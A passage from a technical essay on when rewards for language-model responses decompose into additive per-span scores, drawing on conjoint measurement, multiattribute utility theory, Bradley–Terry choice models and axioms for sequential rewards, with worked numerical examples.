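A response of twenty sentences has over a million groups of sentences, so checking every group would take a lot of work. In 1968, the economist W. M. Gorman proved a result that makes most of these checks unnecessary. Suppose preferences are continuous, every part matters, and two overlapping groups are each preferentially independent of everything outside them. Then their union and their overlap are also independent, and so are the parts that belong to only one of them. For twenty sentences, we therefore only need to check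 the 19 pairs of neighbouring sentences. If each pair is independent, so is every other group.

Unfortunately, the shortcut can fail when options are discrete. Suppose that a response may include any of three sentences, and that a judge ranks the eight possibilities as follows, writing 23 for a response with the second and third sentences only:

123 ≻ 23 ≻ 12 ≻ 13 ≻ 2 ≻ 1 ≻ 3 ≻ nothing

where ≻ means "is better than". The ranking of the options for sentences 1 and 2 is the same with sentence 3 or without it, and the ranking for sentences 2 and 3 is the same with sentence 1 or without it. Both neighbouring pairs pass. But sentence 1 alone beats sentence 3 alone, while 23 beats 12, so adding sentence 2 reverses the order of the other two. Testing neighbours would miss this.

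### Two spans

With only two spans there is no yardstick, and independence no longer ensures that (a₂, b₁) ties with (a₁, b₂). Debreu added this tie as a separate assumption, the hexagon condition. Luce and Tukey used a stronger assumption, now called double cancellation. Let a, b and c be options for the first span, and x, y and z options for the second:

If (a, x) ≿ (b, y) and (b, z) ≿ (c, x), then (a, z) ≿ (c, y).

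To see why a sum requires this, write u for the scores of the first span and v for those of the second. The two assumptions become

u(a) + v(x) ≥ u(b) + v(y)

u(b) + v(z) ≥ u(c) + v(x)

If we add these inequalities, u(b) and v(x) appear on both sides and cancel, leaving the conclusion u(a) + v(z) ≥ u(c) + v(y). The Thomsen condition is the same rule with ties throughout: if (a, x) ~ (b, y) and (b, z) ~ (c, x), then (a, z) ~ (c, y).

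A judge can easily satisfy independence and still violate double cancellation. Suppose that a response consists of an explanation followed by an example, and that a judge ranks the nine combinations from 1 (worst) to 9 (best):

| | No example (y) | One-line example (x) | Worked example (z) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brief explanation (a) | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Standard explanation (b) | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| Full explanation (c) | 5 | 7 | 9 |

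Independence holds because the numbers rise along every row and down every column. A fuller explanation or a fuller example always makes the response better, whichever version of the other it is paired with.

A brief explanation with a one-line example (3) beats a standard explanation with none (2), so adding a one-line example must be worth more than going from a brief explanation to a standard one. A standard explanation with a worked example (8) beats a full explanation with a one-line example (7), so extending the example must be worth more than going from a standard explanation to a full one. Together, the two improvements to the example should be worth more than the two to the explanation. Yet a full explanation with no example (5) beats a brief explanation with a worked example (4). No scores can produce this ranking, though a judge could reasonably hold it, thinking that a worked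 example is of little use to a reader who hasn't had a proper explanation.

If each of the two spans has only two options, independence is enough for each span to have its own score, so an experiment that tests only two versions of each span can't detect a violation of double cancellation.

Johnston (1966), in *The Conjoint Measurement Problem*, restates Luce and Tukey's theorem that a ranking of two-part wholes has an additive representation if it is a weak order and satisfies double cancellation, an Archimedean condition and a strong form of solvability. As before, the scores can change only by a shared scale and a separate constant for each part. Johnston illustrates the theorem with a listener who hears tones that vary in frequency and intensity, and reports only which of two is louder. An experimenter can mark off equal steps in frequency and in intensity by finding tones that sound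 equally loud. If loudness is additive, then two steps of frequency, two steps of intensity, and one step of each must all sound equally loud.

Johnston also notes that the strong form of solvability requires that, for any tone and any setting of one dial, some setting of the other dial matches the tone exactly. Applying this repeatedly leads to an endless range of settings. The later condition, restricted solvability, is milder because it requires a match only when the available options lie on both sides of the target.

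### Finitely many responses

A language model has a finite vocabulary, and developers limit the length of its responses, so only finitely many responses are possible. This means solvability nearly always fails, because we can seldom find a sentence that makes one response exactly as good as another. Without such matches, we can't build a score in equal units.

Gonzales (in the paper on restricted solvability) gives an example of what can go wrong. Two parts have four options each, numbered 0 to 3. The judge ranks the sixteen combinations from 1 (worst) to 13 (best), and tied combinations share a rank:

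| | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| **1** | 3 | 4 | 5 | 7 |
| **2** | 6 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| **3** | 9 | 11 | 12 | 13 |

The ranking satisfies both independence and double cancellation. It also contains three ties, written with the row first: (0, 3) with (1, 1), (1, 0) with (0, 2), and (2, 2) with (3, 0). If the ranking came from adding row and column scores, we could add the three equations and cancel the terms common to both sides, so (2, 3) would tie with (3, 1). But the judge ranks (3, 1) higher, 11 to 10.

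The best-known example of this kind comes from probability theory. Bruno de Finetti conjectured that a ranking of events by likelihood agrees with some assignment of probabilities if it meets a few simple conditions, including a form of independence. Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg refuted the conjecture in 1959 with a ranking of the subsets of five items. Their result applies to text if we treat the items as five sentences that a response can include or leave out. There are then 32 possible responses, and we want a score for each sentence.

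We can build such a ranking by starting with scores of 20, 11, 10, 2 and 1 for sentences 1 to 5. These scores leave some responses tied. Ignoring sentences that both responses include, there are four ties:

| Left | Right | Total for each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 4 | 2, 3 and 5 | 22 |
| 2 and 3 | 1 and 5 | 21 |
| 2 and 5 | 3 and 4 | 12 |
| 3 and 5 | 2 | 11 |

Now suppose the judge follows the scores but breaks ties by always preferring the response on the right. The judge does the same when both responses also share other sentences. The resulting ranking is complete and transitive, and every group of sentences is preferentially independent.

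Still, no set of scores can represent it. Across the four rows, sentences 1 and 4 appear once on each side, and sentences 2, 3 and 5 appear twice on each side, so the two columns must have the same total whatever the scores. But the judge prefers the right side in every row, so the right column's total would have to be higher. *Revealed Invariant Preference* (Caradonna and Chambers, 2024) derives the same contradiction from the same four comparisons by linking them into a chain that begins and ends at the same point. Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg also showed that five is the smallest number of items for which this can happen.

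The violation is slight. Scores of 20.2, 11.1, 10, 2.2 and 1 agree with the judge on 495 of the 496 pairs of responses and disagree only on the first row of the table. For the savings-account answer, the best possible stand-alone scores for the recommendation and the reason get only four of the six pairs right. Whether an exact additive representation exists is therefore a poor guide to how good an approximate one would be.

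Dana Scott gave the full set of conditions for finite rankings in 1964, building on Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg. Take any list of m pairs of responses, (p¹, q¹) to (pᵐ, qᵐ). Suppose that in each position, the options that appear in the p's are the same as those that appear in the q's, counting repeats but ignoring order. Then:

If pᵏ ≿ qᵏ for every k from 1 to m − 1, then qᵐ ≿ pᵐ.

If a response's score is the sum of its spans' scores, the p's and the q's have the same total, so the p's can't win or tie every comparison and also win the last one outright. Independence is the case m = 2, and double cancellation is a case of m = 3. The table from Gonzales and the five sentences both violate the condition for m = 4.

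A finite ranking has an additive representation exactly when it is a weak order and satisfies these conditions for every m. No fixed value of m is enough for responses of every size, because new ways to fail keep appearing as the number of sentences or options grows. In *Probing the Quantitative-Qualitative Divide in Probabilistic Reasoning*, Ibeling, Icard and colleagues (2023) proved a similar result for rankings of events by likelihood, where no finite list of ordinary axioms is enough.

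Fortunately, we don't have to check the conditions one by one. Treat the score of each option as an unknown. Every strict preference for p over q gives a linear inequality,

Σᵢ uᵢ(pᵢ) − Σᵢ uᵢ(qᵢ) ≥ 1

and every tie gives an equation with 0 on the right. The 1 only sets the scale, because we could multiply all the scores by any positive number. Linear programming, a standard method for solving systems of this kind, either finds suitable scores or proves that none exist. For the 32 responses above, there are five unknowns and 31 inequalities, one for each pair of neighbours in the ranking.

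If there is no solution, the method proves it. As Ibeling and colleagues explain, the proof is a set of whole numbers, which are the number of times to add each inequality to reach a contradiction. For the five sentences, adding each of the four comparisons once gives 0 ≥ 4. This is useful in practice because it identifies which judgments conflict.

The same method works when the judge has compared only some of the responses, but finding scores that fit is then weaker evidence that the judge's preferences can be decomposed into span scores. With 100 unknown scores and only a few dozen comparisons between unrelated responses, some set of scores will probably fit every comparison, whatever the judge's real preferences are.

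Scores for a finite ranking are also much less definite than the theorem for continuous options suggests. If a response can include one, both or neither of two sentences, a judge might prefer both to the first alone, the first alone to the second alone, and the second alone to neither. Scores of 1.01 and 1 fit this ranking, and so do scores of 100 and 1, so we know that the first sentence is worth more, but not how much more. *Minimal Conditions for Additive Conjoint Measurement and Qualitative Probability* (Narens, 1974) showed that certain infinite structures with unique scores are limits of finite ones, so scores can become more definite as we add options. But adding options doesn't always help. If switching one span outweighs everything the other spans could do together, as a safety span would for a judge who puts safety first, we can learn from the ranking only that its score is large.

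### Recombining spans

The theorems for continuous options assume that any option for one span can be combined with any option for the others, which isn't true of text. A sentence that begins "The second reason is" makes no sense unless an earlier sentence gave a first reason, and a pronoun may refer to something different, or to nothing, if we change the sentence before it.

We could rank only the responses that make sense. Fishburn's *Additive measurement* shows that, with finitely many options, the full set of cancellation conditions is still necessary and sufficient when the judge ranks only some of the possible combinations. For continuous options, *From local to global additive representation* (Chateauneuf and Wakker, 1993) extends the theory to open, connected subsets. These are roughly regions in one piece where every point has room to move a little in all directions, and sensible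 texts don't form such a region.

However, leaving out combinations also removes the comparisons that could show that span scores don't add up to the score of the whole answer. If we consider only the two savings-account answers in which the reason fits the recommendation, scores of 3 for recommending A, 2 for recommending B, and 0 for either reason fit perfectly. But these scores also give 3 to an answer that recommends A and then argues for B, which the judge rates at only 1. Scores that fit natural, coherent text may never have been tested on the incoherent combinations that a language model could produce.

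### Choosing where one span ends and the next begins

Whether spans are independent depends on where we draw their boundaries. In the savings-account answer, we can merge the recommendation and the reason into one span with four options, and score each option at its original reward. The warning keeps its score of 0.5, and the two spans' scores add up to the right total for all eight answers. The recommendation and the reason still interact, but they do so within one span, so the interaction no longer prevents each span from having its own score.

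When a preference can be represented by adding span scores, merging spans always preserves this, because the merged span's score is the sum of the originals, but splitting a span can make it impossible. Suppose a medicine is safe and a response makes one claim about it. We can score the whole sentence. But if we split it into "The medicine is" or "The medicine is not", followed by "safe" or "dangerous", then "safe" is the better ending after the first opening and the worse one after the second, so no fixed scores for the endings fit both cases. Single tokens are the least promising units for stand-alone rewards because a token's contribution so often depends on the words around it.

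We could avoid every such problem by treating the whole response as one span, but then we would have no rewards for its parts. Larger spans also need many more scores. If two spans have 1,000 options each, scoring them separately takes 2,000 scores, while scoring them as one span takes a million.

Another possibility is to keep the boundaries and describe the second span differently. Instead of noting which account the reason supports, we could note whether it fits the recommendation:

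| | Reason fits | Reason clashes |
|---|---|---|
| Recommends A | 3 | 1 |
| Recommends B | 2 | 0 |

The four rewards are the same, but each is now a sum, with 1 for recommending A and 2 for a reason that fits the recommendation. A judge who marks the recommendation and consistency separately could therefore add the marks without error. But the judge has to read the recommendation to tell whether the reason fits, so the mark for consistency is a context-conditioned reward even though the table is additive.

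## Does it matter that preferences come with strengths or probabilities?

The theorems for rankings ignore how strong each preference is, so even when span scores rank the responses correctly, the reward can be any increasing function f of their sum:

r(y) = f(u₁(s₁) + … + uₙ(sₙ))

*Multiattribute Utility Functions Satisfying Mutual Preferential Independence* (2015) examines which rewards are possible when preferential independence guarantees an additive ranking. The reward itself is a sum only if the function that maps the additive score to the reward is a straight line.

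RLHF depends on the sizes of rewards as well as their order, because the reward model has to predict how often people choose one response over another, and training then maximises the average reward. For example, an even chance of a reward of 1 or 9 averages 5, which is better than a certain reward of 4. Taking logarithms keeps the three rewards in the same order but makes the certain reward better, at 1.39 against an average of 1.10. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, explains that averages continue to represent preferences only if we change the rewards by no more than multiplying them all by the same positive number and adding the same constant.

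### Gambles between responses

A language model can respond to the same prompt in different ways, so choosing between two versions of a model means choosing between two gambles over responses. If a judge's preferences among gambles satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, we can give each response a number, its utility, so that the judge always prefers the gamble with the higher average utility. Training that maximises average reward treats the reward as such a utility.

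The decision theorist Peter Fishburn asked when such a utility is a sum. In *Independence in Utility Theory with Whole Product Sets* (Fishburn, 1965), he noted that most procedures for rating people and products rely on some notion of independence, often without stating it, and he proposed a definition based on gambles. Let a and b be options for one span, and x and y options for another. The judge must be indifferent between

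- an even chance of (a, x) or (b, y), and
- an even chance of (a, y) or (b, x).

In both gambles, each of the four options turns up half the time, and only the pairing differs. Additive independence requires a judge to be indifferent between two such gambles. The judge of the savings-account answers violates it, because an even chance of the two answers in which the reason fits the recommendation has an average reward of 2.5, while an even chance of the two in which it clashes averages 0.5.

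For two spans, we can prove in two lines that the condition is enough. Indifference means that the two averages are equal, so

r(a, x) + r(b, y) = r(a, y) + r(b, x)

If we fix b and y at some reference options a₀ and x₀ and rearrange, we get

r(a, x) = r(a, x₀) + [r(a₀, x) − r(a₀, x₀)]

The first term depends only on a and the bracket only on x, so they can be the two span scores. *Utility Theory for Decision Making* (Fishburn, 1970) extends the proof to any number of spans by changing one span at a time and adding the resulting equations.

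One condition is enough here, however many spans and options there are, whereas rankings require double cancellation for two spans and an endless list of conditions for finite sets of responses. The scores are also more definite. The judge in the earlier example ranked two optional sentences in a way that fit scores of 1.01 and 1, but also scores of 100 and 1. We can tell these apart by offering the judge a choice between the second sentence for certain and an even chance of the first sentence or nothing. The judge will take the certain sentence if the scores are 1.01 and 1, and the gamble if they are 100 and 1.

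However, additive independence is a demanding condition. Fishburn gives the example of a person whose income in each of two years will be either $5,000 or $100,000. One gamble offers an even chance of $5,000 in both years or $100,000 in both. The other offers an even chance of $5,000 followed by $100,000, or the reverse. Each year's prospects are the same in both gambles, so a person with additive utilities would be indifferent between them. Fishburn suspected that many people would prefer the second, which guarantees one year at $100,000. He thought the condition was more reasonable when the parts are of different kinds. Two sentences that do the same job in a response resemble two years of income, so we should expect preferences over them to violate the condition.

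Fishburn's test also assumes that all four combinations are possible. Suppose there are three openings and three endings, but opening 1 makes sense only with endings x and y, opening 2 only with y and z, and opening 3 only with z and x. No two openings share two endings, so we can't construct any of the even-chance tests. Additive scores still imply that an equal chance of (1, x), (2, y) or (3, z) is as good as an equal chance of (1, y), (2, z) or (3, x). Fishburn's condition for incomplete sets of combinations covers such cases by requiring indifference between two gambles whenever each option for each span is as likely in one as in the other.

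### Complements and substitutes

Ralph Keeney introduced a weaker condition in *Utility Independence and Preferences for Multiattributed Consequences* (Keeney, 1971). A span is utility independent of the others if, when the other spans are held fixed, the judge's ranking of gambles over that span doesn't depend on what those other spans are. This implies preferential independence because a guaranteed response is a gamble with only one possible outcome, as Keeney (1976) points out in *Utility Independence Properties on Overlapping Attributes*. Preferential independence doesn't always imply utility independence.

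Suppose that a response has two spans, each utility independent of the other. Let a₀ and x₀ be the worst options, and scale the utility u so that the worst response gets 0 and the best gets 1. Changing x can't alter the ranking of gambles over a, so it can only stretch and shift the utilities of the options for a. The same holds with the spans exchanged. We can therefore write u(a, x) in two ways:

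u(a, x) = u(a₀, x) + h(x) · u(a, x₀)

u(a, x) = u(a, x₀) + m(a) · u(a₀, x)

If we set these equal and rearrange, we get

[h(x) − 1] / u(a₀, x) = [m(a) − 1] / u(a, x₀)

The left side depends only on x and the right side only on a, so both must equal some constant k. Substituting this back gives

u(a, x) = u(a, x₀) + u(a₀, x) + k · u(a, x₀) · u(a₀, x)

When k is 0, the utility is a sum. Otherwise, as Panchal, in *Multi-attribute Utility Theory*, shows, we can multiply by k and add 1 to turn the right side into a product. For any number of spans, the formula is

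1 + k·u = Πᵢ (1 + k·kᵢ·uᵢ)

Here uᵢ is the utility of the option chosen for span i, on a scale from 0 to 1, and kᵢ is the utility of a response with the best option for span i and the worst for every other span. If the kᵢ add up to 1, k is 0 and the utility is additive. If they add up to less, k is positive, and if they add up to more, k is between −1 and 0.

Keeney (1975), in *Multiattribute Utility Analysis*, gives conditions that are fairly easy to check for three or more spans. One span must be utility independent of the rest, and each pair containing that span must be preferentially independent of the rest, so the judge has to consider gambles over only one span. Keeney tried the two-part version on a nurse who ordered blood for a hospital, where the two parts were how often the hospital ran short of blood and how much blood went out of date. He found that they were utility independent,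 and the resulting formula represented the nurse's preferences reasonably well.

To see what a positive k means, take a response with an explanation and an example. The explanation gets a mark of 1 or 2, the example gets a mark of 1 or 3, and the reward is the product of the marks:

| | Weak example (1) | Strong example (3) |
|---|---|---|
| **Plain explanation (1)** | 1 | 3 |
| **Clear explanation (2)** | 2 | 6 |

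We subtract 1 from these rewards and divide by 5 to put them on a scale from 0 to 1. A clear explanation alone is then worth 0.2 and a strong example alone 0.4. These add up to only 0.6, and k is 5. The explanation and the example are complements, since each is worth more when the other is good. The judge prefers an even chance of the best or worst response, with an average reward of 3.5 before rescaling, to an even chance of the two mixed responses, with an average of 2.5.

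A negative k means the spans are substitutes. Suppose a response can give the same safety warning at the start, at the end or in both places. If its utility is 0 with no warning, 0.8 with one and 1 with two, then k is about −0.94. The judge prefers one warning for certain to an even chance of two or none, as with Fishburn's two years of income. But the ranking of the four possible responses is still additive, because scoring each warning as 1 puts them in the right order.

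As k grows without limit, the formula approaches the case of the proof that is worthless unless every step is correct. As k falls to −1, it can describe a response that is fully satisfactory if any one of its spans succeeds, such as a search result that needs to mention a phone number only once. The formula doesn't cover the savings-account answer, because the judge's preferred reason changes with the recommendation.

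The product form also limits the range of the utility. Each factor 1 + k·kᵢ·uᵢ must stay positive, because otherwise improving another span would make the response worse. So u can't fall below −1/k if k is positive, or rise above −1/k if k is negative. *Generalized Utility Independence and Some Implications* (Fishburn and Keeney, 1975) shows that if utility has neither an upper nor a lower limit, either some preferences reverse or the utility is additive. This result doesn't help much with text, because a prompt has finitely many possible responses, so their rewards have limits.

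### Choice probabilities

The Bradley–Terry model leaves even less freedom in choosing rewards than gambles do. It sets the log-odds of preferring one response to another equal to the difference in their rewards, so the choice probabilities determine every difference exactly. We could still add a constant to all the rewards for a prompt, but we couldn't double them, because a 73 per cent preference would become an 88 per cent preference. So if we split each reward into a sum of span rewards, the difference between two responses' sums must equal those log-odds.

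This has a consequence that we can test. Let a and b be two options for one span, and let c be the rest of the response. If the reward is a sum, the contribution of c cancels when we compare (a, c) with (b, c), so

P((a, c) preferred to (b, c)) = σ(u(a) − u(b))

The right side doesn't contain c, so the probability of preferring a to b must be the same whatever surrounding text the two responses share.

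Conversely, if this holds for every span and every pair of options, and the Bradley–Terry model is correct, the reward must be a sum of span rewards. This is because we can turn a reference response into any other by changing one span at a time, and each change adds an amount that depends only on the options involved. As with gambles, we don't need double cancellation or a third span.

The product of marks fails the test. With a weak example, changing a plain explanation to a clear one raises the reward from 1 to 2, so the clear explanation wins 73 per cent of the time. With a strong example, the same change raises the reward from 3 to 6, and the clear explanation wins 95 per cent of the time. The logarithms of these rewards add up exactly and rank all four responses correctly. But they give the clear explanation a 67 per cent chance of winning with either example, when the correct figures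 are 73 and 95 per cent.

The change of scale would also affect training. With the drift penalty, the best model gives each response a probability proportional to its probability under the starting model multiplied by e^(r/β). If β is 1 and the starting model produces the four responses equally often, training on the original rewards would lead to a model that gives the best response 93 per cent of the time, compared with only 50 per cent for the logarithms. But a developer who uses the scores only to pick the best of several finished responses could use either set, because only the ranking matters.

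### Interactions that a change of scale can remove

Psychologists have a similar problem when they use one quantity, such as the percentage of words people recall, to estimate another, such as how much information they have stored. *On interpretation of interactions* (Loftus, 1978) points out that the relation between the two is often an unknown curve. If so, an interaction in the percentages may disappear or even reverse when we convert them into amounts of stored information.

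Equal differences on one scale can be unequal on another. *On the interpretation of removable interactions* (Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of a 100-kilometre drive. Driving at 50 kilometres an hour instead of 40 saves 30 minutes, but driving at 70 instead of 60 saves only about 14. An interaction is removable if some increasing transformation of the scale makes the effects add up, and non-removable if none does.

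Taking logarithms removes the interaction in the product of marks. When two spans have two options each, an interaction is non-removable only if it reverses a preference, as in the savings-account answer, or makes one disappear. When they have three options each, an interaction can also be non-removable because it violates double cancellation. Loftus gives two three-by-three tables that differ in one cell. A change of scale can make the effects additive when that cell is 0.40 but not when it is 0.55, even though the order of the options is still the same in every row and every column.

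Wagenmakers and colleagues call an interaction "borderline nonremovable" when one change has no effect at all in some context. The all-or-nothing proof is an example. In theory, no change of scale can remove its interaction, because tied responses stay tied. But it is hard to show that a difference is exactly zero, and if a judge gave a two-step proof even slight credit for having one correct step, whichever step that was, the interaction would be removable.

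Strong evidence of reversals seems uncommon, at least in one field. Wagenmakers and colleagues examined all 66 significant two-by-two interactions in the 2008 volume of the journal *Psychology and Aging* and classified only four as non-removable. These experiments didn't involve judgments of text, so we can infer little about language models from the proportion. But it does suggest that a study can easily find interactions without showing that an additive ranking is impossible. *The monotonic linear model* (Dunn and Anderson, 2024) offers a statistical test of whether an interaction is removable, which earlier researchers lacked.

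A removable interaction may mean very little to a psychologist studying memory, because the percentage scale is arbitrary. A reward model's scale isn't arbitrary, because the model has to predict choice probabilities. A removable interaction in the reward therefore rules out stand-alone span rewards that fit those probabilities, but span scores that rank responses correctly may still exist.

We can also make the opposite mistake and see an interaction where there is none. Developers often report a win rate, which is the share of comparisons in which a model's response beats one from a fixed baseline. Suppose that two improvements each add 2 to the reward, whether or not the other is present. Against the original response, a response with one improvement wins 88 per cent of the time, and a response with both wins 98 per cent. The first improvement seems to add 38 percentage points to an even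 chance and the second only 10, although their rewards add up exactly. Rohrer and Arslan, in *Precise Answers to Vague Questions*, warn that interactions can appear or disappear in this way when the outcome is binary. We should therefore convert win rates into log-odds before we look for interactions between spans.

### Is the logistic formula itself justified?

Preferences don't require choice probabilities to follow the logistic curve σ. A normal curve, which the psychologist Louis Thurstone used in 1927, is equally natural. It results if a judge's impression of each response is its true reward plus a normally distributed error. The logistic curve results if the errors instead have a particular skewed distribution.

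The test of whether the same change always wins equally often doesn't depend on which increasing function turns differences in reward into probabilities. If the rewards are sums, the rewards for the surrounding text still cancel. No such function can make additive rewards fit a clear explanation that wins 73 per cent of the time next to one example and 95 per cent next to another.

The curve matters more when we predict the effect of several changes together. If a response with either of two changes wins 73 per cent of the time, and the changes' rewards add up, the logistic curve predicts that a response with both will win 88 per cent of the time, and the normal curve predicts 89 per cent. Few datasets could distinguish these predictions. But if each change alone wins 95 per cent of the time, the logistic curve predicts that a response with both will lose about once in 360 comparisons, and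 the normal curve predicts about once in 2,000. When one response nearly always wins, the reward difference we infer depends heavily on which curve we assumed.

Treating log-odds as a measure of how much people care is harder to justify. Nearly everyone prefers a response without a spelling mistake to the same response with one, so correcting the mistake gets a large reward even if nobody thinks it very important. Judges may split almost evenly between two pieces of medical advice even though they all think the choice matters a great deal. RLHF estimates rewards from how consistently people choose one response over another, then averages those rewards as if they measured which gambles people would accept. These two scales could differ, and a preference could be additive on one but not the other.

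Consistency may also vary with the surrounding text. Suppose the same false sentence is corrected in a long response and in a short one. If judges read long responses less carefully, the corrected version will beat the original less often in the long response, even if they value the correction equally in both. The test would then detect an interaction caused by the judges' attention rather than their values.

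Combining different people's choices causes a further problem. Suppose that every judge's rewards are additive, but half the judges care about two improvements, each of which adds 4 to their reward, and the other half are indifferent to both. Overall, a response with either improvement alone beats one without it 74 per cent of the time, whatever other text the two responses share. If the combined choices followed a Bradley–Terry model with additive rewards, a response with both improvements would beat one with neither 89 per cent of the time. It actually wins 75 per cent of the time, because the judges who care already chose the improved response almost every time when it had only one improvement, and the others still choose at random. A reward model would therefore fit these choices better if it treated the improvements as close substitutes, although no judge sees them that way.

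## When do scores add up along a sequence of varying length?

The conditions so far apply to responses with a fixed number of slots. Real responses run from one sentence to thousands, and adding a sentence near the start shifts every later sentence by one slot. Economists faced a similar problem when studying consumption over an endless future, and reinforcement-learning researchers later worked out what changes when a sequence can stop at any point.

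### Dropping a shared opening

Koopmans (1960), in *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience*, studied preferences over programs, which are infinite lists of what a person consumes in each period. Write ax for the program that starts with a and continues with the program x one period later. Bleichrodt, Rohde and Wakker (2008), in *Koopmans' constant discounting for intertemporal choice*, restate his two main conditions:

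- Initial-tradeoff independence: abx ≿ cdx exactly when aby ≿ cdy. Preferences over the first two periods don't depend on what comes later.
- Stationarity: ax ≿ ay exactly when x ≿ y. Dropping a shared first period doesn't change the preference.

They proved that a person who satisfies these conditions, and a few technical ones, ranks programs by a discounted sum:

u(x₁) + ρ·u(x₂) + ρ²·u(x₃) + …, where 0 < ρ < 1

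The technical conditions include continuity and a requirement that the very distant future hardly affects preferences.

Under the two main conditions, dropping a shared first period turns periods 2 and 3 into periods 1 and 2, so they are also independent of the rest. Repeating this step shows that every pair of neighbouring periods is independent of the rest. Gorman's result extends this independence to larger groups, so each period has scores that add up. Dropping a shared first period also produces a second set of additive scores for the same preferences. Two such sets can differ only by a common multiplier and some constants, so each period's scores are the previous period's scores multiplied by the same ρ.

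One of Koopmans's postulates, called non-complementarity in HET Website's *The Koopmans Axiomatization*, splits a program into only two parts, the first period and everything after it. Independence between two parts isn't enough to make scores add up, so the condition on the first two periods matters.

Koopmans showed that, for broad classes of programs, impatience follows from his postulates and need not be assumed. Bleichrodt and colleagues corrected some errors in his analysis, including an unintended limit on how large utility could be. They also note that experiments have challenged stationarity more clearly than any other condition.

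Discounting works badly for text. If each token counts for 1 per cent less than the one before it, the 500th token has less than 1 per cent of the weight of the first, even though the last line of a worked solution is often the answer. Because responses end, the total stays finite without discounting.

Stationarity is a more serious obstacle. In the savings-account example, the reason for A ranks above the reason for B after "open A" and below it after "open B". Stationarity requires both rankings to match the ranking of the two reasons on their own, so these opposite rankings violate it.

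### Openings that multiply the value of what follows

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, replaced infinite programs with finite sequences of moves between states. They assumed that preferences over gambles satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and are also memoryless, meaning that the ranking of gambles over continuations from a given state does not depend on what came before that state.

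If the state contains all the earlier text, this condition is weak, because continuations of different texts then start from different states. To get stand-alone rewards, we have to leave the earlier text out of the state, and the condition then resembles stationarity applied to gambles.

Write t for a span, h for the text after it, and t·h for the two together. If we give the empty text a utility of 0, memorylessness leads to

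u(t·h) = r(t) + m(t) · u(h)

where m(t) is positive. Each span has a reward and a multiplier that applies to everything after it. As in Keeney's formula for complements and substitutes, putting t first can only shift and stretch the utilities of what follows, here by r(t) and m(t).

This formula covers some interactions that a sum can't. In the earlier case, a response's reward was the product of a mark for its explanation and a mark for its example. The formula gives the right reward for all four responses if a plain explanation has a multiplier of 1 and a clear one has a multiplier of 2, with no reward of their own, and the weak example is worth 1 and the strong one 3. It can't represent the savings-account answer, because a positive multiplier never changes which of two reasons has the higher reward.

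A plain sum requires every multiplier to be 1. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh derive this from a stronger axiom called additivity. Suppose that a judge must choose between two gambles:

- a chance p of opening t followed by L, and otherwise N
- a chance p of opening t followed by M, and otherwise K

The axiom requires the judge's choice to stay the same if we replace t with any other opening in both gambles. We can measure how strongly the judge prefers L to M by varying N and K, because a large enough advantage for K over N makes up for getting M instead of L. Memorylessness requires only that the judge prefer the same continuation after every opening. Additivity also requires the preference to be equally strong each time. The product of marks violates additivity because replacing a weak example with a strong one raises it by 2 after a plain explanation and by 4 after a clear one.

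Moves, like sentences, can't be recombined freely, because each move must start where the last one ended. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh therefore needed stronger axioms than those in the earlier theorems.

### Five axioms and what they ask of text

Richard Sutton's "reward hypothesis" holds that we can think of any goal as maximising the expected total of a reward signal. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly which preferences make this true. They proved that five axioms are equivalent to the formula

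u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t) · u(h)

where γ(t) lies between 0 and 1. For three spans, this gives r(t₁) + γ(t₁)·r(t₂) + γ(t₁)·γ(t₂)·r(t₃). Applied to text, with each t a span, the axioms ask the following.

Completeness requires that the judge can compare any two gambles over texts, including fragments and texts of very different lengths. RLHF annotators usually see only finished responses to the same prompt, so they never make most of these comparisons.

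Transitivity rules out cycles, as it does in the theorems for rankings.

Independence requires that a preference between two gambles stay the same when we mix each with the same third gamble. Limits on average behaviour can violate this. Suppose a developer wants the most helpful model that gives harmful answers at most 1 per cent of the time. The developer prefers a model that gives them 1 per cent of the time to a more helpful one that gives them 2 per cent of the time. But if a harmless model handles half the prompts in either case, the rates fall to 0.5 and 1 per cent. Both combinations are then within the limit, so the developer prefers the one with the more helpful model. Bowling and colleagues give a similar example with constrained objectives.

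Continuity requires that when a judge ranks three responses, some gamble between the best and the worst is exactly as good as the middle one. The judge who puts safety before everything else violates both continuity and the Archimedean condition.

The fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference, requires that putting t before two texts multiply the strength of the preference between them by γ(t). When γ(t) is 1, the judge must be indifferent between

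- an even chance of t·h₁ or h₂, and
- an even chance of t·h₂ or h₁.

This resembles Fishburn's test for additive independence, with the opening either present or absent. Let t be "open A", h₁ the reason for A and h₂ the reason for B. Both gambles give an even chance of the recommendation and an even chance of each reason. But only the first can produce the recommendation together with the reason for A, so the judge will prefer it. Changing γ(t) can't make the scores fit the savings-account preferences, because it can weaken or remove the preference between the two reasons but not reverse it.

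The formula follows almost directly from the fifth axiom. Let r(t) be the utility of t alone, and let h₂ be the empty text, which has a utility of 0. The axiom then becomes u(t·h₁) + γ(t)·0 = r(t) + γ(t)·u(h₁). Bowling and colleagues point out that without this axiom, the telescoping sum still works, but its rewards may depend on the entire history.

A proof that is worthless unless every step is correct has no additive representation, but this formula can represent its value if γ(t) is allowed to be 0. Every step gets a reward of 0, with a multiplier of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and the mark that ends the proof gets a reward of 1. The total is then 1 if every step is correct and 0 otherwise. This works only if we can tell whether a step is correct without reading the earlier ones, and often we can't.

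When every γ(t) is 1, the formula is a plain sum, and the five axioms are equivalent to the first four plus additivity. But r(t) depends only on the span, not on its position, so shuffling the sentences of a response leaves its total unchanged, which few judges of text would accept. Stand-alone span rewards are more flexible because they may depend on position.

### Combining objectives that fade at different rates

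The difference between rewards that ignore position and rewards that use it also matters when a judge has several objectives. Pitis considers an agent who chooses between work and play each day. Play is worth 0.5 on the day, and its value halves with each day of delay. Work is worth 0.3, and its value falls by only 10 per cent a day. Adding the two objectives gives these totals:

| Plan | Total value |
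|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 |
| Always work | 3.00 |
| Play once, then always work | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then always work | 3.18 |

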